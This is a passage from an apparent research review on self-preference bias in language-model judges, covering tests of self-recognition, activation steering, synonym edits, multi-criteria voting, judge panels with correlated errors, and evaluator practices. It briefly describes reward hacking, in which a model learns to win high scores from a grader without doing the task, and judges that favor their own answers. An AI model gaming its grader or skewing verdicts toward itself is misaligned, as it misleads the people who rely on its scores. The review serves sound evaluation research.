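The copies trained on "you" and on "Author K" would see the same texts and learn the same correct choices. Both would then rank new answers with no mention of authors. If the copy trained on "you" became more biased than the other, the belief "I wrote this" would be contributing to the bias. If both became equally biased, the cause would be a learned habit of choosing that style, and the results from GPT-OSS and Qwen would need the same explanation. The copy trained on short sentences would test whether preference causes claims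 of authorship. If it does, that copy should start to claim other models' short-sentence texts as its own.

Training shows what can happen in an altered model. To test an ordinary one, researchers could use the direction Ackerman and Panickssery found in Llama 3 8B's internal activity, which controls whether the model says it wrote a text. *Breaking the Mirror* (2025) has already applied this method of changing internal activity to self-preference. Researchers could remove the authorship direction from a judge that hasn't had the training while it grades the matched pairs, and remove a random direction of the same size as a control. If the judge stopped favoring its own answers only when the authorship direction was removed, recognition would be part of how it normally grades. The rival answers should come from other chat models, since the direction may only separate an assistant's text from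 a person's.

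## What reduces the bias in practice?

The most dependable remedy is to keep a model and closely related models from judging that model's answers. Changing the answers, the instructions or the judge can also reduce self-preference. None of these changes has eliminated it, and some make a judge reject its own answers even when they are better.

### Where a small bias matters

A small bias can reverse the ranking of two closely matched models. Suppose model A judges its own answers against model B's, and B has the better answer on 51% of questions.

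If A judges at the average rates that Roytburg and colleagues report, it votes for another model's worse answer 34% of the time and for its own worse answer 38.8% of the time. Assume that A also rejects its own better answer 34% of the time through ordinary error.

| Judge | Votes for A when A is better (49% of questions) | Votes for A when B is better (51%) | A's overall share |
|---|---|---|---|
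| Makes ordinary errors only | 66% | 34% | 49.7% |
| Also favors itself | 66% | 38.8% | 52.1% |

Ordinary errors shrink B's lead but leave B ahead. Self-preference puts A ahead, and under these assumptions B would need the better answer on about 59% of questions to win. Adding more questions would not correct the bias, because it only averages out random errors.

The bias could also build up in training. In reinforcement learning, developers use judge models to score replies, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. A judge that scores its own mistakes too leniently would reward them repeatedly. Pombal and colleagues expect this to speed up reward hacking, in which a model learns to get high scores from the grader instead of doing the task, but they have not tested it.

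In medicine, the choice of judge could influence which model a hospital adopts. Ansari and colleagues cite a review that found OpenAI's models are the most common judges in medical AI studies. Among the eight judges they tested, OpenAI's two models had the largest biases. The eight judges together gave Gemini 3.7 Flash a better average rank than GPT-5.6 Sol (3.9 versus 4.3), but Sol ranked its own answers above 89.5% of the competing ones.

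### Changing the words

Hiding the models' names does little, since a judge can still recognize its own writing. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng therefore changed the writing. They had models read long passages, choose one of four answers to a question and explain the choice. Each model then judged pairs of answers, only one of which was right.

Judges became better at rejecting their own wrong answers after another model, Llama 3.3 70B, replaced two words in each answer with synonyms. The paper gives exact figures for four of the nine judges, whose accuracy in these cases rose by 3 to 7 percentage points. Mistral Small, for example, went from 27% to 34%. Human raters found the edited answers as good as the originals.

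The edit makes a judge less likely to choose its own answer, which lowers accuracy when that answer is right. Counting both the pairs where the judge's own answer is right and those where it is wrong, accuracy rose for six of the nine judges, by up to 5.4%, and fell for three. The largest drop was 2.8%, for DeepSeek-V3, one of the stronger judges with a marked bias.

Mahbub and Feng attribute the improvement to weaker recognition, because the judges also became worse at identifying their own answers. But when Roytburg and colleagues reran the original comparison with substitute answers, Llama 3.1 8B showed no extra preference for its own wrong answers. Llama's overall accuracy improved more than any other judge's after the synonym edit, so removing self-preference is unlikely to be the main reason for its gain.

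The result was similar for code. When the researchers changed the style of programs written by Llama 3.3 70B but not what the programs did, the model chose GPT-3.5's program over its own faulty one 55% of the time, up from 23%. The rate at which it recognized its own programs in those pairs stayed at about 14%.

### Why the bias returns after paraphrasing

Mahbub and Feng next had each judge rewrite the rival's answer in its own words, so that both answers had the judge's style. They expected recognition and bias to fall further, but both rose.

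Mahbub and Feng's explanation is that a judge can favor an answer for its style or for its conclusion. Suppose a question asks why a character left home, and the judge answered "debt" while the rival correctly answered "illness." Rewriting the rival's explanation removes the difference in style, but the judge still believes the answer is debt. They call this shared belief, and it is much the same as the shared-errors explanation of self-preference. The rise in recognition also fits the idea that models claim the answers they prefer as their own, since the rival's text looked more like the judge's after the rewrite.

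The rewriting may also have raised the bias for a different reason, since a judge that disagrees with an answer might paraphrase it less convincingly.

To compare the effects of style and belief, the researchers had the judge write the explanation for the rival's correct option and the rival write the one for the judge's wrong option. The three stronger judges became more likely to choose the correct option, while the weaker ones became more likely to choose the wrong one. Familiar wording can therefore outweigh belief in some judges, although a strong model may also have written a more persuasive explanation than its rival.

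No amount of rewording can remove the part of the bias that comes from belief.

### Asking for separate verdicts, or for reasoning

Yang and colleagues instructed the judge to choose a winner on each of five qualities (relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity) instead of choosing the better answer overall. The answer that wins at least three is the final choice. The idea is that a familiar style is less likely to sway five specific comparisons than one overall impression.

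The researchers tried this on four judges that strongly preferred their own answers, and it reduced the bias by 31.5% on average. Most of the reduction came from LongCat-Flash-Chat, whose bias fell by 69.9%. The other three must have averaged a reduction of about 10% to 19%, depending on how the researchers calculated the overall figure.

The method costs more to run. Judges still picked the winner about as well when one answer was clearly better, but that doesn't show whether they remained accurate on close pairs, where bias matters most. The reported results also leave out judges that underrate themselves, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5. If the method simply lowers a judge's preference for its own answers, it would make those judges underrate themselves more.

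The method's partial success suggests that a judge's overall impression of a text contributes to the bias. That impression could come from recognizing the text, finding it predictable or preferring its style, so the result doesn't favor any of these explanations. The method also can't correct a judge that is wrong about which answer is accurate.

Asking a judge to reason before it votes has reduced self-preference in some tests and increased it in others. An earlier study reported a reduction. Roytburg and colleagues, who used substitute answers as a control, found that reasoning reduced the bias in some judges but increased it in Qwen models and on multiple-choice exams. Yang and colleagues also found that it sometimes increased the bias slightly.

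If carelessness were the main cause, reasoning should help consistently. These results and Claude Sonnet 4.5's at higher reasoning effort fit the shared-errors explanation better.

### Changing the judge's activity

In *Breaking the Mirror*, researchers changed a judge's internal activity while it voted. The judge, Llama 3.1 8B, compared its own news summaries with GPT-3.5's. Three models from other families decided by majority which summary was better. The researchers looked for directions in the judge's activity that separated biased votes from unbiased ones. They found one by comparing averages, as Ackerman and Panickssery had, and another by optimizing it to reverse biased votes.

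The table shows how many votes each method reversed. A good method would reverse every biased vote and no correct ones. The two directions come from trials in which the judge did not know who wrote the summaries. The researchers also fine-tuned a copy of the judge for comparison.

| Method | Biased votes for itself | Correct votes for itself | Correct votes for GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction from averages | 97% | 87% | 23% |
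| Direction from optimization | 97% | 47% | 50% |
| Fine-tuning | 49% | 11% | 8% |

The optimized direction reverses 97% of the biased votes, but it can spoil more votes than it corrects. Suppose a judge votes for itself 100 times and is right 70 times. The optimized direction would correct about 29 of the 30 biased votes and spoil about 33 of the 70 correct ones. Fine-tuning would correct about 15 and spoil about 8. However, the researchers write that they fine-tuned on all the examples, so the training data may have included the test cases.

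The direction computed from averages reversed most of the judge's votes for its own summaries, deserved or not, and far fewer of its votes for GPT-3.5's. It seems to push the judge toward the other model's summary. Either self-recognition or a preference for its own style could explain this. A written reminder about self-preference, which would be much easier to use, corrected none of the biased votes.

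### Why a panel helps less than it should

A panel of judges limits how much one judge's bias can affect the result. In a majority vote of five, a judge that favors its own answer changes the outcome only if the other four are split evenly. Pombal and colleagues tested a panel of five judges from different model families on simple instructions that a program could check. The panel was at least as accurate as its members and less biased, but some bias remained. The quality of the judges mattered more than the variety of model families.

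A panel can dilute favoritism whatever its cause, so this success does not support one explanation of self-preference over another. The results still depend on which judges are on the panel. When Awuni and colleagues compared a balanced panel with panels in which one judge came from the same model family as one candidate, 18.5% of the outcomes changed.

A panel is also less useful when its members make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this with nine judges from seven families. They decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority opinion of 100 people served as the correct answer. With k judges and an average correlation φ between their errors, the panel is worth this many independent votes:

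n = k / (1 + (k − 1) · φ)

If the judges' errors are unrelated, the correlation between them, φ, is 0 and nine judges give nine independent votes. Kohli found a correlation of 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent judges. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6.

The panel was right 72.0% of the time, barely more often than its best member (71.8%). Kohli estimated that independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. On two similar sets of questions, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Methods that gave some judges more weight recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy. A panel can still be the safer choice when an evaluator has no questions with known answers to identify the best judge.

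Models trained on the same text may learn the same mistakes, which can increase the correlation between their errors (φ). Distillation can increase it further by passing on a teacher model's errors and style. If φ rises from 0.2 to 0.6, the number of independent votes that a panel of five models is equivalent to drops from about 2.8 to about 1.5.

Judges can also favor models related to them. Kimi K3's prose resembles Claude's, so a panel with both might have two judges that lean toward Claude's answers, even though the models come from different companies. Pombal and colleagues cite evidence that judges favor models trained on data the judges generated. They add that nobody has settled how to measure such relationships between models.

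A panel of judges can't average out a bias that all its members share, and some biases may be common to nearly all judges. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports that judges' ratings of a text's wordiness correlated at 0.87 with its length, compared with 0.44 for human raters.

### What a careful evaluator can do now

An evaluator does not need a judge when a program or an answer key can settle the question. Self-preference persists even when a model judges by yes-or-no criteria, but Pombal and colleagues reduced it by dropping the criteria on which judges disagreed most.

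For other questions, evaluators should not use the models under test as judges and should avoid their relatives where possible. When one model writes and judges the answers for two versions of a system, its self-preference should not favor either version much, unless one produces text closer to the model's usual style. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) describes such a comparison, in which GPT-5.1 wrote and judged all the answers. The researchers also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 judge a sample of 50 questions as a check.

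An evaluator should test a judge on the task it will perform, using questions with known answers, and include substitute answers from other models as a control. Yang and colleagues recommend repeating such tests because a new version of a judge may behave differently. They also recommend screening judges before using their verdicts in training. An evaluator with enough known answers can also correct the verdicts afterwards. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) describes a method that lowers a judge's confidence where it is too high, such as for answers from its own family. The method reduced this overconfidence and improved the judge's predictions.

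Showing a judge every pair in both orders also tests whether the order affects its choice. If a judge picks its preferred answer with probability p regardless of order, and its two choices are independent, its verdicts will differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never more than 50%. Awuni and colleagues' Gemma judge changed its verdict on 78.8% of pairs, so it must have been following the order of the answers. An evaluator should replace such a judge before trying to correct its self-preference.

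When results are close, an evaluator can recalculate the ranking leaving out one judge at a time, and treat two models as tied if their order changes. When mistakes could harm patients, physicians should also check a sample of the medical answers, because even when all nine of Kohli's judges agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time.
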